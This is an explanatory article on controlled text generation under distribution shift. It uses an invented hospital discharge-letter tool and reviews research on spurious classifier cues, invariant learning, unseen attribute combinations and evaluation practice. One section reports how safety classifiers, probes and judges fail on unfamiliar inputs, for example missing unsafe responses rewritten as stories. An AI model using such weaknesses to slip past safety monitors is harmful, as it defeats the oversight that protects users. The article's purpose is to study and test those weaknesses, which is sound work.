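# Evidence that controlled text generation stays reliable when inputs change

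## What is controllable text generation, and what would count as assurance?

Controllable text generation means getting a language model to produce text that has a property chosen in advance. The property, or attribute, can be a tone, a topic, a reading level, a fixed format or the absence of abuse. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it draws the next token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Control adds a condition to that distribution. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a controlled text X as

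P(X | C) = p(x₁ | C) × p(x₂ | x₁, C) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, C)

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens and C is the set of requested attributes. They also require the text to stay fluent, helpful and varied. Without that requirement control would be easy, because a model could repeat one cheerful sentence forever and score perfectly on cheerfulness.

C is only a request, though, and the output may not satisfy it. *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) distinguishes a condition, which can be tested on the input, from a constraint, which can be tested only on the output. An evaluator, which may be a rule, a classifier, a second model or a person, has to check whether the finished text has the attribute. The share of outputs that pass is the control effectiveness, a term used in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using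 Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026).

A hypothetical hospital sends every patient home with a discharge letter. Doctors write these letters for other doctors, so the hospital uses a language model to rewrite each one at a US sixth-grade reading level, roughly that of an eleven-year-old. The new letter must keep every medicine and warning. The system works in English at first, but the hospital later wants to use it in Tigrinya, a Semitic language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with about ten million native speakers and very little digital text.

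This tool is invented, but hospitals have built similar ones. At NYU Langone Health in New York, Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite 50 real discharge summaries for patients (*Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries*). The trial protocol *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* describes a German tool, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5, that aims for the intermediate language level B1. Developers also have to choose a target reading level for English, since the American Medical Association recommends grade 6 and the US National Institutes of Health grade 7 to 8, according to *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes*.

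### The families of control method

The hospital could impose the reading level in several ways, and real systems often combine them.

Prompting puts the request into the model's input, sometimes with a few worked examples, without changing the model. It is easy to start but can take a lot of work to get right. The physicians at NYU, for example, went through hundreds of versions of their prompt over six weeks.

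To fine-tune the model, the hospital would collect letters paired with good plain-language versions and train the model further on them. This adjusts its parameters to make that kind of output more likely.

With filtering, the model writes several candidate letters, a classifier scores each for reading level, and the tool sends the best one or rejects them all.

A more intrusive approach changes the token probabilities while the model writes. FUDGE, a 2021 method described by Liang and colleagues, multiplies the model's probability for each possible next token by a classifier's estimate that the finished text will have the desired attribute. Suppose the model gives "hypertension" a probability of 0.6 and "high" (as in "high blood pressure") 0.4, and the classifier estimates that the letter has a 0.2 chance of being easy to read after "hypertension" and a 0.8 chance after "high". The products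 are 0.12 and 0.32. Rescaled to sum to one, they become 0.27 and 0.73, so "high" is now more likely than "hypertension".

At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a formal rule. This suits requirements like formats and required words, but "easy to read" is hard to state as a formal rule.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. In the simplest version, developers record the activations for hard texts and for easy ones, take the difference Δh, and add it to the activations h as the model writes.

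Constrained decoding follows an explicit rule. The other methods take their definition of "easy to read" from examples in the prompt, the training pairs, the classifier's labelled texts, or the contrasting texts used to compute the steering vector. Those examples came from particular letters, written in a particular language and period.

### How the inputs can differ

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or texts on which developers built and tested a system and those it processes in use. The usual test of a language system hides such differences. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) explain in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades researchers commonly split one collection of data at random into training and test sets. This random split makes the test data resemble the training data.

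The standard classification of distribution shifts is based on which part of the distribution changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to large models. Let x be a letter and y the correct answer to a question about it, such as whether it needs a bleeding warning.

- In a covariate shift the letters change, but the right answer for any given letter stays the same. A new ward joins the scheme and writes in its own style.
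- In a label shift the mix of answers changes, while letters with a given answer look as they did before. The hospital opens a clinic for blood thinners, and the share of letters that need the warning doubles.
- In a concept shift the right answer itself changes. New guidance requires a warning for a pair of drugs that had none last year.

For somebody running the tool it is more useful to sort shifts by what changed at the hospital. There are at least eight possibilities.

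- Wording: one doctor writes "warfarin 5 mg od" and another writes "warfarin, five milligrams once a day". The instruction to the model can vary too, and Liang and colleagues warn that minor changes to a prompt can alter the output a good deal.
- Topic: the hospital tested the tool on heart patients and now feeds it cancer letters.
- Source: the letters come from another department or another records system. In a study at Lausanne University Hospital, *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) learned from their clinicians that some of the test letters came from surgery and had a simpler structure than letters from other services, which may have flattered the models' translation scores.
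- Language: the move to Tigrinya. Here the target changes along with the input, because the usual reading-grade formula has its numbers fitted to English.
- Unseen combinations of attributes: the developers tested easy letters and they tested reassuring letters, but never an easy, reassuring letter with twelve medicines in it. In *Seen to Unseen* (2023), a dialogue system that takes its instructions as codes in front of the text produced the requested kind of utterance 43.15% of the time for combinations it had met in training, and 33.50% of the time for new ones.
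- Decoding settings: a technician raises the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, or lowers the maximum length, and the last warning falls off the end of the letter. Lorandi and Belz generated all outputs in a standard way before comparing systems because such differences can masquerade as differences between methods.
- Model version: the vendor replaces the model behind the tool. Results from the German trial will be evidence about Claude 3.5 with that prompt, and its successors would need their own.
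- Passage of time: new drugs, new abbreviations and new patients arrive even if nobody touches the software.

These changes can happen together. Switching to Tigrinya changes the language and the evaluator, and probably the source of the examples too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts a change in the automated judge as a distribution shift in its own right.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tests how much ordinary drift matters. It groups real English prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models by month, type of user and location. For each of 192 pairings, it compares a model fine-tuned on prompts from the group under test with one fine-tuned on another group's prompts, using GPT-4o to pick the better answer. The model from the other group lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the shift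 was between types of user. Two equally good models would each lose half at most, so the effect is large. But the 73% doesn't measure how much worse the answers were, because a model can lose most comparisons by small margins. The models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the judge rated answers overall without checking for a chosen attribute. The result gives the hospital a reason to test across wards and months, but not an estimate of how many letters will go wrong.

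### Three claims that people run together

Suppose a vendor tells the hospital that its tool "produces sixth-grade discharge letters". The vendor might mean only that the letters score at a sixth-grade reading level. A doctor would probably assume the letters are also correct. The hospital needs both to be true of the letters it will actually feed in, and each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

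The reading level is the easy part to measure. The usual yardstick is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which Major, Shah and colleagues (2026) give in *Readability of AI-Generated Patient Visit Summaries in Orthopedic Surgery* as

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula uses nothing else. "Take one pill a day" and "Take ten pills a day" have the same number of words and syllables, so they get the same grade.

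The NYU study by Zaretsky and colleagues found that rewritten summaries were easier to read but often not completely correct. The average reading grade level fell from 11.0 to 6.2, a very good result. Two resident physicians then checked each rewritten summary against the original, for a total of 100 reviews. They rated the text completely correct in only 54 reviews and raised a possible safety concern in 18. Omissions were the most common fault, but there were also inventions. One rewritten summary gave chest pain as the reason for admission, though chest pain appeared nowhere in the original account of the hospital stay.

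The researchers attributed much of the omission to the control itself. They had tuned the prompt for readability, which rewards short sentences and short documents, and the average summary shrank from 1,520 words to 338, so some content had to be left out. Their tool also had an easier task than the one in the invented example here, since it did not have to keep a full list of medicines. Correctness was hard to measure, because the two reviewers of a summary agreed only 48% of the time on whether it deserved the top accuracy rating.

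A reading score can also err in the other direction. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of AI-written clinic letters, describes a study in which simplification lowered the estimated reading age only from 17 to 16. But fifteen patient representatives rated their understanding of the diagnosis at 4.41 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for the original letters. The sample was small, but the tool apparently made the diagnosis easier to understand even though it missed its readability target.

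Separate averages also don't show how often a letter meets both requirements. If 95% of letters reach the reading level and 95% keep every medicine and warning, the share that do both could be from 90% to 95%, so the hospital should count those letters directly.

It also matters which letters were tested. The NYU summaries were in English and came from one medical service in a single month, June 2023. Major and colleagues examined 982 patient summaries from a commercial AI tool in an orthopaedic clinic in Kentucky. The average reading grade was 9.3, and only four summaries reached sixth grade. This was a different product, working from recorded conversations, so the finding does not refute the NYU result. But it does mean that a hospital cannot assume AI will write at a sixth-grade level because it did so elsewhere.

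### What assurance adds

A benchmark score is a number from a fixed set of test cases. Assurance is justified confidence that a system is good enough for a stated use under stated conditions. For the hospital tool, it might begin with a claim like this, with invented figures: fewer than one letter in a thousand omits or alters a medicine or warning. The claim would cover letters for adults leaving general medicine, where the original is in English on the hospital's template, the tool uses one named model version at fixed settings, and a nurse checks each letter before it is sent.

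That sentence commits the hospital to a failure rate for a specific use under specific operating conditions. A benchmark can't determine what that rate should be, because it depends on how much harm a failure does and how many letters the hospital sends. NYU Langone's records held 5,025 discharge summaries for the month of the study. At that volume, a vendor could advertise a tool as 99% reliable even if it dropped a warning from about fifty letters a month.

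Assurance also needs an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. The argument must explain why these test letters are representative of next year's, why the evaluator would have caught a missing warning, and what happens when the nurse is busy. An assurance case sets out such an argument in a structured form. The hospital can also use the stated conditions to recognize when it should no longer be confident in the claim. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that once the data shift, developers can no longer rely on the assumptions they made in building the model. If the vendor changes the model or a new ward joins, the old claim no longer applies until somebody checks it again.

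A use is high-stakes when a wrong output can do serious harm before anyone catches it. Discharge letters are high-stakes because the patient is at home, often without a clinician to ask. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* notes that poor discharge communication is associated with medication errors and readmissions. The stakes depend on the use, so the same model would be a low-stakes system if it rewrote a canteen menu that didn't include allergen information.

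"Low-resource" has two meanings, and either can apply to a project without the other. A low-resource language is one with little text for training and testing. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (Gaim and Park, 2025) lists one public corpus for training Tigrinya language models. It has 40 million tokens, while English training sets have trillions. The existing Tigrinya resources are mostly news, and the paper names healthcare among the fields that still need work.

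A low-resource setting is one with few labelled examples, few qualified reviewers or little computing power, whatever the language. The Lausanne hospital worked in French, which has plenty of text. But its rules kept patient data off outside servers, so Xu, Pythoud and colleagues ran models of at most 24 billion parameters on three graphics cards. Two clinicians rated the patient-friendly letters, which were based on 14 originals. For another task, summaries meant for doctors, the team used automatic scores because it could not get enough expert time. A hospital that adapts its tool to Tigrinya will probably have little medical text to train on and few clinicians who can read the result and notice a missing warning.

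## Why does control weaken when inputs differ from the training data?

Most control methods learn an attribute from examples, and what they learn may not hold for other text. In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) worked out how this happens when a classifier filters a model's output. They studied toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable text.

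Let x be a text, and let y be 1 if it is toxic and 0 if it is not. Each prompt h gives its own probability distribution over replies, p_h(x). (Here h can stand for a whole conversation up to that point.) Zheng and colleagues assume that there is also a true probability p*(y | x) that a text is toxic, which stays the same whatever prompt produced the text. The developer wants replies to h that are not toxic. By Bayes' rule these follow

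p_h(x | y = 0) ∝ p_h(x) × p*(y = 0 | x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Nobody knows p*, so the developer fits a classifier p_θ(y | x), with adjustable parameters θ, and uses it instead. The labelled texts for this have a distribution of their own, p_D(x). They might be comments from a news site. Fitting means choosing the θ with the lowest average loss on them:

R_D(θ) = average of −log p_θ(y | x), for x drawn from p_D

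The loss that matters in use is the same average, but with x drawn from p_h instead of p_D. If p_D rarely produces a certain kind of text, mistakes on that kind add almost nothing to the training loss, so the classifier may make many of them. If it does, the filter will fail on a prompt that produces mostly that kind of text, even though the true relation between text and toxicity hasn't changed. This is a covariate shift, and it is hard to avoid in a chatbot because every prompt has its own p_h.

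In a hypothetical example, a fifth of the replies to a prompt are toxic, and a filter passes 95% of the harmless replies and 10% of the toxic ones, so 2.6% of the replies that get through are toxic. If the filter passes 60% of the toxic replies to another prompt and the other rates stay the same, that share rises to 13.6%.

### A classifier that learned grammar

Zheng and colleagues give the example of an internet forum where rude posts are full of grammatical mistakes and civil ones have few. Grammar predicts toxicity well on that forum, so a classifier trained there will use it. A language model makes few grammatical mistakes, so the classifier labels its toxic replies as civil and they pass the filter. A correlation like this, which holds in the training data but not elsewhere, is called spurious.

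They then created this situation on purpose. They took reader comments from CivilComments, an archive from online news sites, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 insert mistakes into the toxic ones. In the resulting training set, toxic comments averaged 6.1 errors and the others 1.8. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to make the grammar cue more useful. In the test set they reversed the cue, so that the harmless comments had the mistakes. The classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small language model BERT, had an accuracy of 0.06 on the test set, while guessing would have scored about 0.5. Accuracy this far below chance shows that the classifier had learned to rely heavily on the grammar cue.

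That test is extreme, since real cues usually weaken and seldom reverse. In a more realistic test, the team trained BERT on ordinary comments with no planted cue and tested it on GPT-3 text that human annotators had labeled. Some of the prompts for GPT-3 were sentence openings from the web, and the others came from a template that asked, for example, for a statement by an announcer in a heated conversation about sports. The classifier's F1 score was 0.54 on replies to the web prompts and 0.16 on the templated ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most of the toxic texts and most of the texts it flags are toxic.

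Probably only part of that difference is due to the classifier. F1 also depends on how common toxic texts are, and the two sets came from different versions of GPT-3.

Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, showed a similar pattern. Its agreement with the human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.36 on the web prompts and 0.15 on the templated ones. The researchers suggest that the web prompts were closer to the forum text for which Perspective was designed. Kappa can also fall because the texts are harder for people to judge, so this is weaker evidence than the grammar test. The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so the measurement cannot be repeated after that.

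### Training on what stays the same

Zheng and colleagues tried to repair the classifier with invariant learning. The idea is to train on several sources of text, called environments, and to keep only the patterns that hold in all of them. If bad grammar goes with toxicity on Reddit but not in the comments of the *New York Times*, a classifier that relies on grammar will do well on one and badly on the other. Invariant risk minimisation turns this into a constrained problem. With R_e(θ) as the average loss in environment e,

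minimise R₁(θ) + … + R_m(θ), subject to θ minimising R_e(θ) in every environment e

So the same classifier has to be the best possible one in each environment separately. This is hard to compute, because every constraint is an optimisation problem of its own. A method called V-REx replaces the constraints with a penalty on uneven performance:

R₁(θ) + … + R_m(θ) + β × Var(R₁(θ), …, R_m(θ))

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier that relies on grammar has losses of 0.1 on Reddit and 0.7 on the newspaper site, while one that relies on the words has 0.45 on both. Without the penalty, training favors the grammar classifier because its total loss is 0.8, against 0.9 for the other. The variance of its two losses is 0.09, so with β = 10 the penalty raises its total to 1.7. The word classifier has the same loss on both sites, so its total stays at 0.9 and training favors it instead.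 The team also tried MMD and CORAL, two related methods that push the classifier to represent texts from different environments in statistically similar ways.

In the reversed-grammar test, the researchers split the training comments by whether they had more or fewer errors than the median, and applied a strong penalty. Accuracy rose from 0.06 to 0.16. A random split gave 0.08, so splitting by errors helped. But the classifier was still wrong about five times out of six, even though the researchers knew exactly what the false cue was.

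Usually nobody knows. For that situation they proposed EVIAN, short for "Environments via Negativa", which builds the environments in three steps.

1. Corrupt every training text so as to destroy its real connection with the attribute and keep the false ones. One version scrambles the words, on the assumption that toxicity depends on their order: "we shouldn't respect" a group of people is an insult, and "shouldn't we respect" them is not. Another version discards the text and keeps only metadata, such as which identity groups the comment mentions.
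2. Train a simple classifier to predict the attribute from the corrupted data. Anything it gets right, it should be getting right through false cues.
3. Rank the original texts by that classifier's predictions and cut the ranking into groups. These groups are the environments, and invariant training then runs on the uncorrupted texts.

The scrambling assumption looks doubtful, since most insults are still insulting when their words are reordered. In the tests on GPT-3 text, the scrambled version had a higher loss than ordinary training in every comparison.

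The results for the other versions depended on how the researchers chose β. When they tuned it on a held-out part of the training comments, no invariant method improved significantly on ordinary training. After they tuned it on labelled samples of the GPT-3 text itself, V-REx on the metadata environments cut the loss on templated prompts from 1.02 to 0.69, but there was still no significant gain on the web prompts. F1 on the templated prompts only rose from 0.14 to 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.11 across five runs. The loss fell mostly because the classifier became less confident in its wrong answers. A developer who has labelled samples from deployment could also add them to the training data, which might well help more.

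### Do newer safety classifiers generalise better?

Developers now build safety classifiers from models many times larger than BERT, which had 110 million parameters, or train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a large model's activations as input. Both are nearly perfect on familiar data. In tests from 2025 and 2026, many of them still failed on unfamiliar data, though some did much better than others.

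Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. On the usual test, which mixes all the datasets and splits them at random, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. (AUC is the chance that a malicious prompt gets a higher score than a harmless one.) When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. Probes trained without the HarmBench dataset detected only 43% of its harmful requests.

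Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But the drop was just as visible in datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

Fomin also tried seven remedies related to invariant learning, though not V-REx itself. They changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the directions in activation space that identify the dataset. Those directions partly overlap with the ones that carry information about harm, so deleting them also removes some of that information. This overlap may be the main reason that false cues are so hard to train away.

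*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer modern parallel to the grammar cue. Its probes for malicious requests scored above 98% on familiar data but detected at most 31% of HarmBench when they had not been trained on it. To find out why, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious requests but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified most of these harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests from two of the datasets, the share classified correctly rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. The probes had learned the phrasing of malicious requests as well as alarming words, which led them to wrongly flag 40% to 80% of harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process". On unfamiliar harmful requests, probes on a Llama model with 70 billion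 parameters did worse than probes on the version with 8 billion.

Both of these studies classified prompts, whereas an output filter has to classify what the model writes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four published safety judges on that task. These judges are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Another model rewrote 100 responses in new styles, and human annotators checked that the safety labels still held. When the responses read like stories, the judge from HarmBench missed 36% of the unsafe ones, up from 12%. Google's ShieldGemma went from missing 50% to 70%, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 hardly changed and missed 2%. Style alone produced the HarmBench judge's increase, but the increase amounts to only twelve texts because just 50 of the responses were unsafe.

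Two other studies found similar results. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the model that did best on public benchmarks failed on most of the newly written prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges with good validation scores performed near chance under some shifts. A very large current model may still judge better than these classifiers, but a good score on a benchmark that resembles the training data is not enough to show that it does.

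### New combinations of familiar attributes

Control can also weaken when every attribute appeared in training but their combination did not. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces the CompMCTG benchmark to test this. It uses four collections of reviews with 8 to 40 combinations of attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense. The easiest version leaves a single combination out of training, while the hardest, called Few-Shot, trains on as few combinations as possible while still including every individual attribute.

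The table gives the average percentage of attributes that a separate classifier found in the text, for combinations that were in the training data ("seen") and those that were not ("unseen").

| Method | How it sets the attributes | One left out: seen | One left out: unseen | Few-Shot: seen | Few-Shot: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | trains with attribute labels in front of each text | 78.9 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 65.9 |
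| Contrastive Prefix | trains a short vector for each attribute | 83.8 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 57.6 |
| Distributional Lens | learns attributes separately, then looks for their overlap | 84.8 | 55.6 | 87.8 | 51.5 |
| FUDGE | reweights tokens with a classifier | 59.4 | 42.1 | 58.0 | 40.9 |
| PPLM | adjusts activations with a classifier | 41.1 | 40.6 | 43.1 | 40.2 |
| LLaMA-2 | five examples in the prompt | 62.6 | 40.8 | 62.8 | 43.0 |
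| ChatGPT | five examples in the prompt | 56.6 | 49.2 | 56.6 | 49.5 |

Every method lost accuracy on unseen combinations. Distributional Lens scored best on seen combinations but lost about 30 points on unseen ones, so a ranking based only on seen combinations would have picked a method that generalises badly. PPLM lost almost no accuracy, but only because its accuracy was already low. On one of the four collections, it scored no better than guessing. The versions of LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT in the table are more than two years old, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

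How much control weakens depends heavily on which attribute combinations are held out of training. Zhong and colleagues also made a split called ACD, which can hold out half of the combinations. They designed it to make the attribute pairs in training differ as much as possible from those in the test. On Fyelp, a collection of restaurant reviews, CTRL lost 5.65% of its accuracy under this split. When they chose the half at random, the loss was near zero. A random split of combinations can therefore hide the problem, much as a random split of texts does.

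The paper that introduced Meta-MCTG suggests that control weakens because models overfit to the attribute combinations in their training data. A model that has seen "positive, sport, past tense" may treat a request for "positive, sport, present tense" as nearly the same and write in the past tense. Meta-MCTG is a training method meant to reduce this overfitting. It takes a trial step on one batch of combinations, measures the loss on a second batch that recombines the same attributes, and then updates the model to reduce both losses. This improved accuracy on unseen combinations in 94.4% of cases, but never by more than 3.64 points. The method can't be used in the Few-Shot setting, where the training data is too sparse to recombine.

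### When the control method leaves its own training range

In the failures described so far, the shift comes from a new prompt, source or combination, but the control method itself can also cause a shift. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) studied the concept bottleneck, a design in which a short list of numbers, called the code, carries the requested attributes into the language model.

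In their system, an encoder turns a review into a code with one block of 32 numbers per attribute. A small classifier reads each block and predicts its attribute. An injector uses the code to adjust the language model's activations, and the model learns to reproduce the review. Every code in training comes from a real review, but in use the system receives only a request such as "negative, female, bar, past tense" and has to make up a code to match.

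One obvious way to find a code with the right attributes is to start with some code and adjust it in 50 small steps, each making the classifiers more confident that it has those attributes. Bing and Shao call this classifier inversion. The classifiers accepted the resulting codes, but the text did not reliably have the right attributes. On Fyelp, with four attributes, an outside evaluator found the right attribute 41% to 47% of the time across four language models, compared with 42.5% by chance, even though all the attribute combinations came from the training data. One output began "class class class Class" and kept repeating the word. The training records showed no sign of the problem.

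The inverted codes were far outside the range of codes from real reviews. Bing and Shao measured each code's distance from the centre of the training codes, scaled by how much the training codes vary. This distance was about 1.0 for a real review's code, but 3.3 for the inverted codes on GPT-2 and 3.7 on LLaMA-3.2 1B. The inverted codes' average distance to their ten nearest training codes was also about four times that of a real review's code. The injector had not been trained on such codes, and on LLaMA it changed the activations about 40 times as much as it did for a real review.

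Nothing in the search keeps the code near the real ones. Moving the code further out in the right direction makes the classifiers more certain, which keeps lowering the loss. A classifier fitted to real codes gives little information about whether a code is realistic.

If this explanation is right, keeping the code near the training range should help, and it did. Bing and Shao tested several ways to do this. The table shows the percentage of correct attributes on seen combinations.

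| How the system gets the code | GPT-2 (124M) | LLaMA-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier inversion alone | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| With a penalty for distance from the average code | 57.5 | 52.9 |
| With a penalty for distance from the average code for each requested attribute | 60.7 | 52.7 |
| Random draw from a fitted distribution of codes | 57.2 | 70.0 |
| Fitted prior | 67.7 | 81.7 |

Another penalty is zero for any code within two standard deviations of the average, so it doesn't pull those codes towards the centre. It still raised accuracy by 8.5 points on GPT-2 and 9.0 on LLaMA, which is good evidence that the problem was codes leaving the range.

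The best method, the fitted prior, is a small network that learns to predict the code from the labels, without searching. Because it minimises squared error, it learns roughly the average code for each combination of labels. Averaging helps because reviews with the same attributes can have quite different codes depending on their wording, and the average removes those differences. When Bing and Shao averaged the codes of 256 real reviews with the same labels, the result was within 0.4 points of the fitted prior.

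The fitted prior scored 55% to 76%, depending on the language model, on an attribute combination that was not in the training data. This range should be interpreted with some care because it comes from a single combination, a negative review of an American restaurant, written by a man in the present tense. The evaluator also tends to label nonsense "negative", "male" and "present", which is correct for three of the four attributes. Classifier inversion on LLaMA averaged 64% on this combination while producing gibberish. The ACD split, in which half of the combinations are unseen, is a fairer test. On the three models with results for both methods, the prior scored 56% to 70% on this split and inversion scored 48% to 53%.

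The prior also did not beat the best existing method. On GPT-2 Medium, which the CompMCTG baselines used, it reached 61.5% on the left-out combination, compared with 68.7% for CTRL with Zhong and colleagues' training. The diagnosis is more useful, but it applies only to systems that feed a code through an injector. Methods like PPLM also optimise against a classifier, but they add terms that keep the text fluent, which may prevent the worst of the problem. Many steering vectors are computed from averages of real activations, without optimising against a classifier, and fail on some inputs for other reasons.

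### What a test should look for

A classifier that relies on a false cue will fail when the cue doesn't match the attribute, so a test should deliberately include such cases. For the hospital's reading-level filter, these are letters with short sentences and difficult content, and letters with long sentences and easy content. The hospital can also restyle letters without changing their meaning and see whether the filter classifies them differently. It should also hold out whole wards or records systems for testing, and check the filter on letters that its own model writes.

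Testing a model on an unfamiliar dataset may not reveal that it relies on a shortcut, because the dataset may contain the same shortcut and the model will then still score well. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found such shared shortcuts in question answering. Models trained on most of the alternative datasets relied on the shortcuts in SQuAD, a standard dataset, about as much as a model trained on SQuAD did, or more.

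A test of attribute combinations should hold out several that differ clearly from those in training and report the results for each separately. It also needs a baseline of deliberately bad text. If gibberish scores 64%, a system's score of 65% is very little evidence that its control works.

Searching for a code that satisfies a classifier can fail even on ordinary requests, so testing more unusual inputs won't necessarily expose the problem. A sign of failure is that the system's own classifier accepts the text but an independent evaluator or a human reader does not. Poor fluency is another sign. In Bing and Shao's GPT-2 runs, the penalty cut perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds the text, from 132 to around 20. Developers who can see the codes can check even earlier, by measuring a code's distance from the training codes before the model generates any text.

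## Do reported control scores measure control?

A control effectiveness score depends on the evaluator, which is usually a classifier and can make errors on unfamiliar text. So a high score may come from good control or from an evaluator that misses failures.

Published scores are also hard to compare. Lorandi and Belz point to three papers on sentiment control, which means making text positive or negative. Each team used different prompts and a different classifier. One classifier was trained on IMDb film reviews, and the other two on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Nobody can tell from these papers which method works best.

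### Twelve systems under the same conditions

Lorandi and Belz ran 12 systems themselves to compare them fairly. In September 2023 they searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and found 44 papers on controlling sentiment, topic or required keywords. Only ten came with public code and trained models, and two of those used topics that didn't match the others. They kept the other eight and added two methods that other papers often use as baselines, and two general chat models, Falcon 40B Instruct and LLaMA-2 70B Chat, which they controlled by prompting. The systems are mostly from before 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do, but more informative about how researchers measure control.

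Nearly every system continued the same 7,231 prompts, drawn from four datasets, with three random seeds. Three classifiers checked sentiment and another three checked topic, and a system's score was the average over the three. No people rated the texts. For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could set their results beside those in the original papers:

| System | Attribute | Original paper (%) | Shared conditions (%) |
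|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| Prior CTG | topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| DisCup | sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| DExperts | sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| BOLT | sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM | sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW | sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| CAT-PAW | topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five of the eight scores fell. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant, but with eight pairs a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. One system, DExperts, accounts for most of the disagreement. Without it, the correlation is 0.74.

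DExperts steers a model with two smaller ones, one trained on text that has the attribute and one trained on text that lacks it. Its control score was about 50% with all three classifiers, which is what a system would score if it ignored the request. Either the method has almost no effect on these prompts, or its code did not work properly when outsiders ran it. Lorandi and Belz treated each system's code as a black box, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

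Human ratings give some support to the first. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) paid workers to rate 50 outputs per method from 1 to 10, with three raters per output. DExperts raised the average positivity rating of text from the language model Mistral only from 7.26 to 7.39, while the typical standard deviation was 0.51.

CAT-PAW did much better in the comparison than in its original paper, so the original evaluations did not always overstate performance. Part of its gain on topic may be an artefact, though, because CAT-PAW has labels for only one of the four topics compared, science and technology, and every system scored highest on that topic.

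The choice of prompts also affects the score. One of the four datasets consists of 35 short openings, such as "In conclusion", that PPLM's developers chose for their own evaluation. PPLM scored 82.2% on those openings and 73.8% across all four datasets.

### Averages over several attributes

When a system has to control several attributes at once, researchers usually report the average of the separate scores. Lorandi and Belz also counted the outputs in which sentiment and topic were both right:

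| System | Sentiment (%) | Topic (%) | Average (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 53.9 |
| PPLM | 59.7 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 51.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat, no examples | 87.6 | 55.7 | 71.6 | 48.4 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct, no examples | 67.9 | 40.7 | 54.3 | 29.3 |
| Multi CTG | 50.1 | 24.9 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

Prior CTG produced both requested attributes in little more than half of its outputs, so its average score of 75.2% overstates how often it did what the user asked. The average of the two attribute scores can never be lower than the joint score (the share of outputs with both attributes) and is nearly always higher. If a share a of outputs has one attribute and a share b has the other, the share with both lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. For Prior CTG this range is 50.4% to 64.9%, so even the highest possible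 joint score would be about ten points below the average.

The gap between average accuracy per attribute and the share of fully correct texts grows with the number of attributes. If a system gets each of five attributes right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, all five are right in only 59% of outputs. Zhong and colleagues also average their CompMCTG scores over attributes, so the share of fully correct texts must be lower than those scores.

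Averages can also hide a complete lack of control. With two sentiments and four topics, a system that ignores the request will get the sentiment right half the time, the topic a quarter of the time, and both an eighth of the time. Multi CTG's scores match these figures almost exactly, so its average of 37.5%, which could be mistaken for weak control, is what a system with no control would score.

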